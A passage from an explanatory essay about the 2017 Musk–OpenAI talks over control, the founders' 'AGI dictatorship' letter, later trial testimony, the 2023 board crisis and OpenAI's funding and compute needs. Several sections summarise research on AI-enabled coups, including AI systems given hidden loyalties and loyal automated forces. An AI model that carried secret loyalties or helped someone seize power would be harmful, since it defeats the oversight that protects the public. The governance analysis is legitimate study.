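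The cap table that Birchall sent Musk that month would have given Musk 51.20% of the company and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Each of the three would have owned a little over a fifth as much as Musk, about double the ratio that Zilis had suggested in August. The remaining 15.77% was apparently for employees, some of whom the table lists by name or nickname.

Birchall described it as the table "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". This complicates OpenAI's account, which lists majority equity first among the demands it says it turned down, because two of the founders had themselves proposed a majority for Musk, or had at least worked within his limit. OpenAI admits that they came close to accepting his terms.

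In another September exchange, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk a cap table, possibly the same one as before, with details of what each founder could invest. Sutskever could put in more than $2.5 million only by borrowing from Altman or Brockman against stock he owned. Musk was still not satisfied. "Guys, you are pushing too hard here," he replied. "I'm not ok with this."

Altman testified that Musk had started much higher. "An early number that Mr Musk threw out was that he should have 90%", he told the jury, according to *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026). Altman said Musk later lowered the number but always wanted a majority. The published documents from 2017 confirm that Musk wanted a majority, but not that he asked for 90%. Zilis's notes hint at a stake well above 51%. If Musk's three partners had each held a tenth of his stake and the employees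 nothing, he would have owned about 77%.

Altman also objected to the split for a reason unrelated to AGI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) quotes his testimony that although Musk was offering a lot of money and a famous name, Altman "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya", whose work the proposals undervalued. In August 2017, Zilis had recorded a similar argument from Brockman, that Sutskever had in effect contributed millions by giving up his pay at Google.

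OpenAI says Musk gave two reasons for wanting such a large stake. He said he needed $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he had suffered in the past from not having full control. The first is a reason to want money, not control. A 51.2% stake would have been worth $80 billion once the company was worth about $156 billion. The second is about control, but shares would not have given him much of it under the board plans the founders were discussing.

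### Three seats or four

In texts on 4 September, Zilis asked, "So what power does having a certain % of shares have?" As she understood the proposal, Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of them, whichever was more, and the board would hold all the power. Brockman replied that the question was when the company would switch to a traditional board, if it ever did, presumably meaning one that the shareholders elect. After such a switch, whoever held a majority of the shares could have decided everything.

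Sutskever then suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. With three votes out of six, Musk could have blocked any decision but not passed one alone. In the early hours of 13 September, Musk asked for four seats. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly".

Musk's plan gave four board seats to the investors in the first funding round, most of whose shares he would own. Holders of common stock would elect three more directors, in practice the other three founders. Each new lead investor or ally would probably bring another director, and the board would add some independent members. Musk was aiming for about twelve directors, or sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

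Assuming that his appointees voted with him, the two plans compare like this.

| Directors | Musk's seats under the 4 September proposal | Musk's seats under his 13 September plan |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 (57%) |
| 8 | 3 (38%) | 4 (50%) |
| 9 | 3 (33%) | 4 (44%) |
| 12 | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) |
| 16 | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) |

With sixteen directors the plans are identical, and Musk called 25% his minimum comfort level. The fourth seat mattered most at the beginning, when it gave him a majority. He was also right that he could lose that majority quickly, since one new director would have reduced him to a tie and a second would have put him in the minority.

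Musk wrote that the board could add a person only if "all but one existing board member agrees", and that the same rule would apply to removing someone. On a board of seven, six directors would have to agree, so any two could block a new member. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven and preserved his majority for as long as he liked.

The rule also protected Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, because any two of them could have stopped Musk from filling the board with his friends. But it favored the side that already had a majority. If each side blocked the other's candidates, the board would have stayed at four against three, and the three could never have removed one of the four. Promising a seat to a new investor would not have changed this, because the seat would have carried no vote until someone filled it.

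This is an inference from the rules in the email, and Musk did not present it as his aim. He wrote that he was "super tired", and he may not have worked through the consequences. He added that, in his experience, boards of sensible people almost never come down to a single vote. He also thought that if everyone else they invited turned out to be against the founders, "we should probably lose". It doesn't sound as though he was planning to freeze the board at seven.

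The need for money would also have pushed Musk to expand the board, since investors who put in hundreds of millions of dollars usually expect a seat. But his majority would have let him decide whether to take their money. In August, the other founders had asked for an end to his control that did not depend on his goodwill. A fixed date or a rule that the board must grow would have provided one, but Musk's plan had neither.

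News accounts of the plan differ because they count the board seats at different stages of it. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Musk wanted four of seven seats. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports four of twelve, a third of the board, which would not have given him control.

### Who would be chief executive

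Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. The evidence from the time is the September 2017 letter, in which Brockman and Sutskever questioned both men's reasons. Musk had apparently told them he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so everyone would know who was in charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports much the same explanation from the trial, that "people needed to know he was in charge".

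The title of chief executive would have added little to Musk's formal power while he had four of the seven directors, because he could have hired and dismissed chief executives as he liked. It would have mattered more once he lost that majority, because a chief executive still chooses the staff, sets the priorities and knows more about the company than the directors do, and boards don't often dismiss founders.

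Brockman and Sutskever also had a practical objection. Musk was already running Tesla and SpaceX, and they feared he would make decisions without knowing enough. On a call in September, Brockman asked how much of Musk's time they should plan for. Musk said OpenAI would be his "top priority" for the coming weeks but did not say what would happen after that.

Brockman was blunter on the witness stand. "He did not and does not know AI," he said of Musk, adding that he had not expected Musk to put in the time to get good at it. As an example, he said Musk had seen and dismissed an early version of the software that became ChatGPT. This may well be true, but by 2026 Brockman had strong reason to make Musk look like a poor choice. In August 2017, he and Sutskever had been prepared to give Musk nearly full control in return for five to ten hours of his time a week.

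### The corporation of 15 September

The same September call settled more than Musk later suggested. According to the notes that OpenAI published, Sutskever preferred a new company "beholden to the mission" to an ordinary one alongside the non-profit. Musk agreed. He said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up, and he promised to work out the details the next day and move as quickly as possible. They would keep the name OpenAI. In a text that month, Musk told Zilis and others to get going on the B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya", and added that there was still no word from Altman.

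Birchall registered the corporation on Musk's instructions on 15 September as Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. One person can control any number of a B-corp's shares or board seats, so registering one did not settle the argument about how much control Musk would have.

At the trial Musk admitted that he had ordered the paperwork but said the company "turned out not to be" needed. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reports that he described the talks as "brainstorming". By mid-September they had gone well beyond that, as the founders had exchanged a cap table with percentages to two decimal places and a plan for the board. The registration alone would not show this, because registering a company is cheap and commits nobody to using it.

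Those documents also support Musk's complaint, made in testimony, that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously". They had never signed anything, but two of them had proposed a table that gave him a majority. A week before he received their letter, he had ended his board email by writing that he had "a really good feeling about this".

Musk's account of the company's purpose is harder to reconcile with the record. He told the jury that a for-profit that helped the non-profit was fine, "but it can't become the main thing". Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight* reports that he called it a "subsidiary", which would mean the non-profit controlled it. He also testified that investors' profits would have been capped and that the company would have closed once somebody had worked out AGI.

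On the September call, Musk said he would not shut down the non-profit, but only that it "should still exist in some form". Sutskever had no opinion, as long as "the main entity", by which he evidently meant the new company, had something philanthropic about it. Musk's board plan has no seat for the non-profit, and Field's description of the cap table mentions no shares for it. Without a seat or shares, the non-profit could hardly have controlled a company in which Musk owned 51%. Neither the call notes nor the board plan includes a limit on profits or a provision for closing the company after AGI.

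Musk may have been remembering a different version of the plan, as Zilis counted more than twenty variations, according to TechCrunch. But the version the founders got furthest with was not a subsidiary.

### How long "initial" would have lasted

Musk never denied wanting initial control. He testified that it "would make sense" because he was "providing almost all the money", and that he would have lost it as other investors came in. In many start-ups, an investor who takes most of the risk wants a say in how the company spends the money, and gives up part of that say when others share the risk.

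The argument holds up well for shares. If the company had issued new stock equal to just 2.4% of its existing stock and Musk had bought none of it, his 51.2% stake would have fallen to 50%. The argument is much weaker for control, because his four board seats did not depend on his percentage. Musk himself made the comparison with Tesla, telling the court that he once had a majority of the company and now owns about 15%, as Ortutay reports. He is still Tesla's chief executive despite the smaller stake.

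Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but was unwilling to sign a contract to that effect. OpenAI also argued that Musk had given no assurance he would ever give up his majority on the board. The documents partly support these accounts. Zilis's notes confirm that Brockman and Sutskever asked for a binding limit, and Musk's email of 13 September contains no such limit, only his expectation that things would change. The accounts of Musk's refusal to sign and of Altman's discomfort at the time come from Altman's memory. The September letter supports his account of his discomfort, since Brockman and Sutskever wrote that Altman "stood his ground" on long-term control while they were ready to ignore it.

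*OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI. In his best-known example, the others asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman recalled Musk answering that he hadn't thought about it much, "but maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called the moment "hair-raising".

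No published document from 2017 records this remark. OpenAI gave a similar account in January 2026, four months before Altman testified, but it was on the same side as Altman and preparing for the same trial. Altman introduced the quotation with "something like", so the wording may not be exact.

The remark is plausible partly because Musk's board plan attached the right to appoint four directors to a class of shares that he would mostly own. Shares, unlike a chief executive's job, can be inherited. Unless the founders wrote a different rule, Musk's heirs could have received his shares and chosen the four directors themselves.

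## The argument against an "AGI dictatorship"

A week after Musk wrote that he had a good feeling about the board talks, Sutskever sent the September 2017 letter on behalf of himself and Brockman. The first part is addressed to Musk and another to Altman, and in the last the two men admit their own failings. The phrase "AGI dictatorship" comes from the part addressed to Musk. They told him that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and to avoid such a dictatorship. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

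Brockman and Sutskever worried about "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", though they did not define "AGI dictatorship". The term, then, means one person holding unchecked power through control of AGI. Even a kind person would be a dictator if nobody could overrule them. Altman took the same view at the trial, where he testified that AGI should not be under one person's control "no matter how good their intents are", as Fortune (2026) reported.

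The letter also doesn't explain how control of a computer system would become power over people. Rulers normally depend on soldiers, police officers and officials, and can fall when enough of them stop obeying. AGI might do the same jobs without ever refusing. Bill Hibbard made this point in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), a year before OpenAI was founded. He thought AI was more likely to help a small group gain power over everyone else than to turn on humanity, and he warned that robot soldiers could tempt even well-meaning leaders into a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise describes a dictator building a completely loyal automated army and police force that put down any uprising.

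### Monopoly, loss of control and the singleton

A monopolist who overcharges everyone can still lose in court, be taxed or go to prison, whereas an AGI dictator would decide whether the courts operated. But a monopoly could lead to a dictatorship. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests how such a company could make its lead permanent, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its favour.

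An AGI dictatorship, in which an AI system reliably obeys one person, is nearly the opposite of loss of control, in which the system has escaped its makers and obeys nobody. Research that makes AI more obedient therefore reduces the danger of losing control but may increase the danger of dictatorship, unless somebody also settles who gives the orders.

An AGI dictatorship is easy to confuse with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton". His paper *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. A world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. The idea is broader than an AGI dictatorship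 because no person has to be in charge, but narrower because a singleton must cover the whole world, whereas an AGI dictator might rule only one country.

Bostrom thinks that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A good one could stop arms races, which independent states may be unable to do. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because there would be no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. Someone could therefore want a democratic singleton and still agree with everything Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk. Musk did not distinguish between a singleton and a dictatorship when he complained about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world".

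### What Brockman and Sutskever argued

Their case against the proposed company has five steps.

1. OpenAI exists to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship.
2. The company under negotiation would give Musk a path to absolute control of AGI.
3. Musk says he does not want to control the final AGI, but he has negotiated as though control were extremely important to him. He may therefore keep it when the time comes.
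4. His colleagues could not stop him by leaving, because a company on its way to AGI would matter more than any individual.
5. The founders could create some other structure that avoids the danger.

Brockman and Sutskever objected that the structure would allow Musk to become a dictator, though they did not predict that he would. They even accepted that he currently meant to give up control. They had a good reply to anyone who called the objection insulting, since Musk had applied the same standard to Hassabis. He thought it was bad enough that Hassabis could misuse AGI, and had never waited for proof that he would.

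Musk had also committed himself in writing to the first step of this argument. In April 2016, a *New York Times* writer asked for his reaction to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears about AI hysterical. Musk answered that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and that this was why he and the others had created OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes the exchange. The letter applied the objection to control by one person to Musk himself.

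### Musk's replies

Musk answered nine minutes later, at 2:17 p.m., that this was "the final straw". He told the others to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money for a start-up. At 3:08 he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit. These times come from the court exhibit, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces. OpenAI's website lists all three messages at 2:17, evidently by mistake.

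On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep the non-profit and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't leave for something else. Musk replied "Ok". By that evening almost everyone at OpenAI had apparently heard that the for-profit plan had been abandoned.

Musk did not answer the argument about dictatorship in either of his messages. He responded at the trial, saying he had found the letter "somewhat disingenuous". He thought the others really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as many shares as possible, Bloomberg reported. He also testified that Altman had supported the plan at first and then turned Brockman and Sutskever against it, according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*.

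The letter gives some support to the suspicions that Brockman and Sutskever invented a fear of dictatorship to get more shares and that Altman put them up to it. They admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and they credited Altman with holding firm on long-term control. But they said the money had kept them quiet about control, because they thought their equity was good enough and saw no reason to worry. In the same letter they offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire, which they would hardly have done if they were after more shares. They also questioned Altman's motives at some length, which is odd if he had put them up to it.

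### Whether Musk really had a path to control

Musk argued that his control would have been temporary. But under his own board rules, his appointees could have blocked new directors, so Brockman and Sutskever were right that he could have kept control.

The word "absolute" is harder to justify. Even with four votes out of seven, Musk would have had to obey the law and rely on engineers to run the system. His control would have been absolute only if AGI had made the law and the engineers unimportant. The founders expected that it might, which is why they used a word that would be an exaggeration for an ordinary software company.

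The founders may have been wrong to look for the path to an AGI dictatorship in shares and board seats. These give someone legal authority over a company, but whoever can give an AI system instructions can direct what it does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their most advanced AI internally, describes a hypothetical executive who, along with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system and begins using it to gain power for the group. The executive does not need a majority stake in the company to do this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) add in *AI-enabled coups* that a chief executive could use AI's research and hacking skills to give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.

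No one has seized power in this way, so these scenarios can't be checked against real cases. They still expose a gap in the 2017 talks. Even if the four founders had split the shares equally, one who had the passwords could still have tried to seize power this way.

One of the letter's "smaller concerns" was about Cerebras, a chip start-up that the founders were thinking of buying. In July Sutskever had told Musk that exclusive access to Cerebras's design could put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. Sutskever now had a strong sense that Tesla would be the buyer, and he objected that Tesla's duty was to its shareholders. He did not mention that Musk ran Tesla, and so would have controlled the hardware even if he had lost every vote at OpenAI.

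The weakest step is the inference from how Musk bargained to how he would behave later. Many people insist on running a young company because they are paying for it, and have no wish to rule the world. But Brockman and Sutskever had no better evidence. Someone can sincerely promise in 2017 to give up control in 2021, but by then control may be worth far more and a competitor may seem about to win. A binding promise is the obvious way to settle the doubt, because someone who really means to give up control loses little by signing one. If Altman is right that Musk refused to sign one, that refusal is better evidence than the letter's example, Musk's demand to be chief executive.

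### "Some other structure"

Brockman and Sutskever praised the existing non-profit, which they thought had succeeded because Altman was "a genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They did not describe the structure they preferred or repeat their August demand for a fixed end to Musk's control. The counterbalance depended on both men staying, and Musk left the board five months later.

OpenAI also needed someone to fund it and make its decisions. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that their chance of success was greatest with Musk. By their own account, then, refusing him made it more likely that Hassabis would win. They thought Hassabis might become a dictator too, but they did not compare that risk with the risk of Musk becoming one.

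Whether refusing Musk control reduced the risk of dictatorship depended on how much losing him would hurt OpenAI's chance of reaching AGI first. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI has a 20% chance of getting there first with Musk in control, and a 30% chance of ending in a dictatorship if it does. If a rival gets there first, the chance of a dictatorship is 50%. The total risk with Musk is 6% from OpenAI plus 40% from rivals, or 46%. Now suppose a safer structure cuts OpenAI's own risk from 30% to 10%, but losing Musk cuts its chance of getting there first to 8%. The total rises to 46.8%, so refusing him makes things slightly worse. If OpenAI's chance without him is 12% instead, the total falls to 45.2% and refusing him is right.

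If Musk was safer than the likely rivals, the case for refusing him control depended on how much his departure would hurt OpenAI's chances of success. Musk soon came to believe that OpenAI had no chance on its current path, which would make a safer structure worthless. OpenAI's later success suggests that its chances without him were much better than he thought. If Musk was no safer than the rivals, refusing him was right however much his departure hurt its chances, provided that the new structure was safer.

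### Cases the definition does not settle

A majority owner's percentage of shares does not show whether they could become a dictator, because that depends on who can remove whom. If the owner can replace the directors, an independent board offers little protection, since the owner can dismiss any director who objects. If someone else appoints the directors and the board alone decides what the AI does, the owner may become the richest person in history without being a dictator.

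Under the five-person foundation board Altman proposed in June 2015, nobody would have had absolute control, but any three members could have outvoted the other two. That is an oligarchy, and nearly all of Brockman and Sutskever's objections to a dictatorship apply to it too, since rule by three people differs little from rule by one for anyone outside the board. Their letter was about a single dictator because Musk was the one asking for control.

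Brockman's plan for OpenAI to end up as a "government project", which he dated only with two question marks, raises another difficulty. Unlike a company, an elected government has courts, a legislature and elections to restrain it, but it also has an army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a head of state could use AI's strategic advice to place loyal AI systems in the military. They note that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Handing AGI to a government would avoid a dictatorship only if the checks on that government still worked after AI systems had replaced the people who might refuse an order.

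Altman says Musk once suggested that control could pass to his heirs. This is plainly the kind of power the letter opposes, and it also removes Musk's main defence, because a promise by him to give up control would not bind his heirs. Death has always put some limit on dictators. But Bostrom thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance might be "perpetually stable", and a dictatorship passed from parent to child with the same technology might last as long.

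### The power to quit, and November 2023

Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that near AGI, the company would be much more important than any individual. The terms they were about to accept also included a non-solicit agreement, which would have weakened the check Musk was pointing to.

This disagreement resurfaced in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, whose members included Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive. Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that the directors asked him to gather evidence and that he gave them a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Helen Toner, another director, cited no single cause, but a pattern in Altman's honesty and candour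 and "his resistance of board oversight", as Click2Houston (2026) reported. Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

The board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he returned five days later, after employees protested. Microsoft had offered to take Altman, Brockman and other staff into a new subsidiary, so they could have left together and carried on working. Investors led by Microsoft also pressed for his return and for changes to the board, as Fortune (2023) reported, and they got both. Even Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part and threatened to resign unless the board resigned, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

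Musk was right that quitting was a very powerful threat, since a company that can replace one scientist cannot replace most of its staff in a week. But in 2023 the employees used that threat to protect Altman, the chief executive, from the directors who were trying to check him. Nobody in 2017 seems to have considered that staff might side with the chief executive. Many presumably did so because they trusted Altman, and some because they owned shares that would have lost their value. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion by the time he testified. In 2017, he and Brockman had admitted that the equity they expected had stopped them from pressing Musk about control.

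The board may have handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever said that his fellow directors had rushed, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. If the board had prepared better and published its reasons, more of the staff might have supported it.

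The episode doesn't make Altman a dictator either, since he needed both his employees and Microsoft to get his job back. Power at OpenAI was more widely spread than its legal documents indicated, but many of those who held it had money in the company. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. The old directors had talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. With that merger, a handful of people would have transferred control of one leading laboratory to another within days.

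Staff can protect a chief executive or bring one down only while the company needs them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), summarizing research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, identifies leaders inside AI projects as the greatest risk, especially once they have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal to them alone. Employees would then have no leverage in threatening to quit, which is a better reason to distrust that power than the one Brockman and Sutskever gave.

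### Later chief executives

Except for its remarks about how Musk negotiated, the letter's argument applies to anyone who runs a company close to AGI. Altman is the obvious next case, as chief executive of OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation under a non-profit (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial*, 2026).

 

OpenAI took its present form in October 2025. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the non-profit still controls the business and is overseen by two state attorneys general. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk argued the non-profit had become secondary. The jury did not have to resolve this dispute because the case ended on the question of timing.

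Altman has much less formal power than Musk asked for in 2017. He testified that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, only an indirect one through Y Combinator, Bloomberg reported. No published plan gives him a majority of the board. But the directors in 2023 also had the legal power to dismiss him, and his dismissal lasted less than a week. The attorneys general can enforce charity law, but they would first have to discover that someone was misusing an AI system while they could still stop it.

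The argument also applies once again to Musk, since he did not set up xAI as a non-profit and SpaceX now owns it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* concluded that neither side had offered "a clean, reassuring story about AI governance". That seems fair, because each man made a good case against trusting the other.

If the 2025 research on access is right, a company that took the letter seriously would need rules for the AI system as well as the board. It could keep records of who instructs its most capable models, require several people to approve any change in whom those models obey, and let outsiders search the models for hidden loyalties.

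## Money, computing power and the end of the pure non-profit

Musk had questioned the non-profit form even before OpenAI's launch. A year later, in December 2016, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was advancing quickly and that he feared OpenAI would stay behind. According to trial exhibits reported by Field, he wrote that choosing a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because there was less urgency.

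Six months later, Sutskever argued that a charity could not pay for enough computers. This was a better argument, and it was a much bigger reason the founders turned to investors.

### Why Sutskever wanted bigger computers

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters mattered less than good ideas. On 12 June 2017, in an update that OpenAI later published, he explained what had changed. A laboratory can use its computers to run many experiments at once or one big experiment quickly, and he thought 95% of progress came from the big experiments. Until recently a large cluster had helped only with running many experiments, so a university group could keep up with Google. Then researchers learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks, and the smallest cluster that could compete became 10 to 100 times larger.

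His example was OpenAI's Dota program. Each experiment on the one-on-one game used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the five-on-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months. Musk replied that they should find "the least expensive way to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

A month later Sutskever sent a more general argument under the subject line "The business of building AGI".

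1. Neural networks are among the earliest and simplest ideas about AI, and they worked once computers were fast enough. Slow computers may therefore explain all the past failures.
2. Breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers cannot keep the details in their heads. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model.
3. The speed of the hardware determines how big a model a laboratory can train in 7 to 10 days, so hardware limits which breakthroughs are possible.
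4. Given enough hardware, researchers will find the algorithms that are still missing.

The first three steps support the view that AGI needs fast computers. The fourth is the much stronger claim that fast computers are nearly enough. Sutskever admitted that nobody knew how to build a system that was curious or could adapt to unfamiliar situations. He compared AI researchers to physicists, who he thought would quickly work out the universe with a big enough particle accelerator, but this claim about physics is also a guess.

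The 7-to-10-day rule did not last. Laboratories later trained their largest models for weeks or months, which used more computing than the rule allowed and made hardware even more important.

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. He wanted 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. OpenAI's hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he had "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

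### How the forecasts turned out

Sutskever put dates on many of his predictions in the updates of June and July 2017.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dota program masters the one-against-one game | July 2017 | August 2017 |
| OpenAI solves adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an AI) | End of August 2017 | Still unsolved years later |
| A physical robot hand solves a Rubik's cube | September 2017 | Altman was still planning the demonstration in December 2018 |
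| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | Close: GPT-3 came out in June 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 |
| AI proves a long-standing open theorem | July 2020 | Years late |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Years late |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Not solved |

He was often right about what AI would eventually do, but he usually expected it too early. His largest error was about robots, which he expected to advance at least as fast as AI's ability with language.

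Sutskever also predicted that AI hardware would get ten times faster every year for four or five years. Chips improved far more slowly, but laboratories increased their computing anyway by buying more chips and running them for longer. According to OpenAI's counterclaims, GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1, which came out two years earlier. Sutskever's rate would have given a hundredfold increase over that time. Laboratories therefore used more computing than he predicted, and got less of it from better chips at no extra cost.

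Sutskever's $10 billion budget for AGI was too low. Brockman testified that OpenAI now spends $50 billion a year on computing power, up from $30 million in 2017, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. At that rate, OpenAI spends $10 billion in about ten weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the company's projected computing bill rose by more than $250 billion between February and July 2026.

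Some of that computing is used to answer customers' questions, which Sutskever's estimate presumably left out. Somebody might also have built AGI for less money by another route. But $10 billion was far too little for the route OpenAI took, so the case for outside money was even stronger than the founders realised.

### China and the "government project"

On 13 July Brockman told Zilis that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that the non-profit had been right early on but might not be right now. A week later Sutskever listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among OpenAI's next tasks.

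China came up the following day. Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", he wrote, and called this "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and set out three stages:

1. a non-profit doing AI research, until the end of 2017
2. a for-profit doing AI research and hardware, from 2018
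3. a government project, with the date left as "??"

The for-profit was already under discussion, so China was at most an extra reason for it, and not a very good one. A company with more staff, suppliers and investors has more people who might leak its secrets, although it can also afford better security. A government project is a more natural answer to foreign spies, because a state can classify research and vet everyone who works on it. A state can also spend billions without expecting a profit. Brockman may have had either advantage in mind, but none of the published emails develops the third stage.

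OpenAI's executives also discussed getting money from several governments at once. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* summarises reporting by *The New Yorker* on a "countries plan", under which OpenAI would have played world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Such a bidding war would have offered China the technology that Musk feared it would steal. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which "all of the nations need to give us funding". OpenAI replied that nobody took such a plan seriously and that people had only discussed ideas for encouraging cooperation. *The New Yorker*, which reviewed documents from the time, maintains that the plan was real.

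### Donations

OpenAI still needed money when the talks with Musk collapsed in September 2017. In November, Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million for 2018 and noted that more money would not speed up the work. The founders thought they would need $10 billion in the long run. In his journal, which OpenAI published in part, Brockman ranked a B-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded non-profit second, and quitting to start something new third.

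Donations were the safest option for the mission, because donors have no right to profits. In September, Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever believed the founders could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. But Altman also told her that Holden Karnofsky, a leader in the effective altruism movement, disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI remained a charity. Altman suggested $100 million, which would have covered two-thirds of the 2018 budget.

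Musk thought donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion. He complained that Bill Gates had not even stopped by the office, and that Dustin Moskovitz had donated but never showed up. He had been more confident in November 2015, when he told Brockman to announce a commitment of $1 billion because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. He promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". A full $1 billion would have paid for more than six years at the 2018 rate. That could have postponed the need for investors, though not for long if costs really were growing exponentially.

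Sutskever testified that the search for donations had "reasonable success", WIRED reports. Donors could probably have kept OpenAI going for another year or two, but there is little sign they would have given $10 billion.

### The coin offering

By January 2018 the founders were considering an initial coin offering, or ICO, in which an organisation sells digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says the plan was meant to raise the whole $10 billion and involved a for-profit subsidiary. Zilis later called the ICO an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would apparently have been paying for future computing time.

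A coin offering could have spread the funding across thousands of people, so that no one person could stop it as Musk had. But $10 billion was far more than any such offering had raised.

On 21 January Altman warned Musk that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns about the ICO and possible unintended effects in the future". He didn't list the concerns. One obvious problem is that OpenAI would have sold strangers a claim on its computers before knowing what they could do. It might later have had to choose between honouring the tokens and withholding a dangerous system. Altman planned to consult the whole staff the next day, and Musk replied, "Absolutely".

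Ten days later Musk refused to support the offering, which he expected to cause "a massive loss of credibility". CryptoSlate's *Court filings reveal Elon Musk blocked OpenAI’s ICO plans* reports that his lawyers later claimed he personally stopped it. According to OpenAI, he had agreed to the plan in mid-January and said it solved the long-term funding problem. The emails confirm his refusal but don't show the earlier agreement. They also suggest that Musk was not the only obstacle, since Brockman replied that the decision matched "the evolution of our own thinking".

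### Tesla as a "cash cow"

Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk his own analysis on the last night of January. DeepMind's running costs were about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and he guessed they had since doubled. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $20 billion a year in profit and could easily afford this. OpenAI, he wrote, was "burning cash" and had no way to reach that scale.

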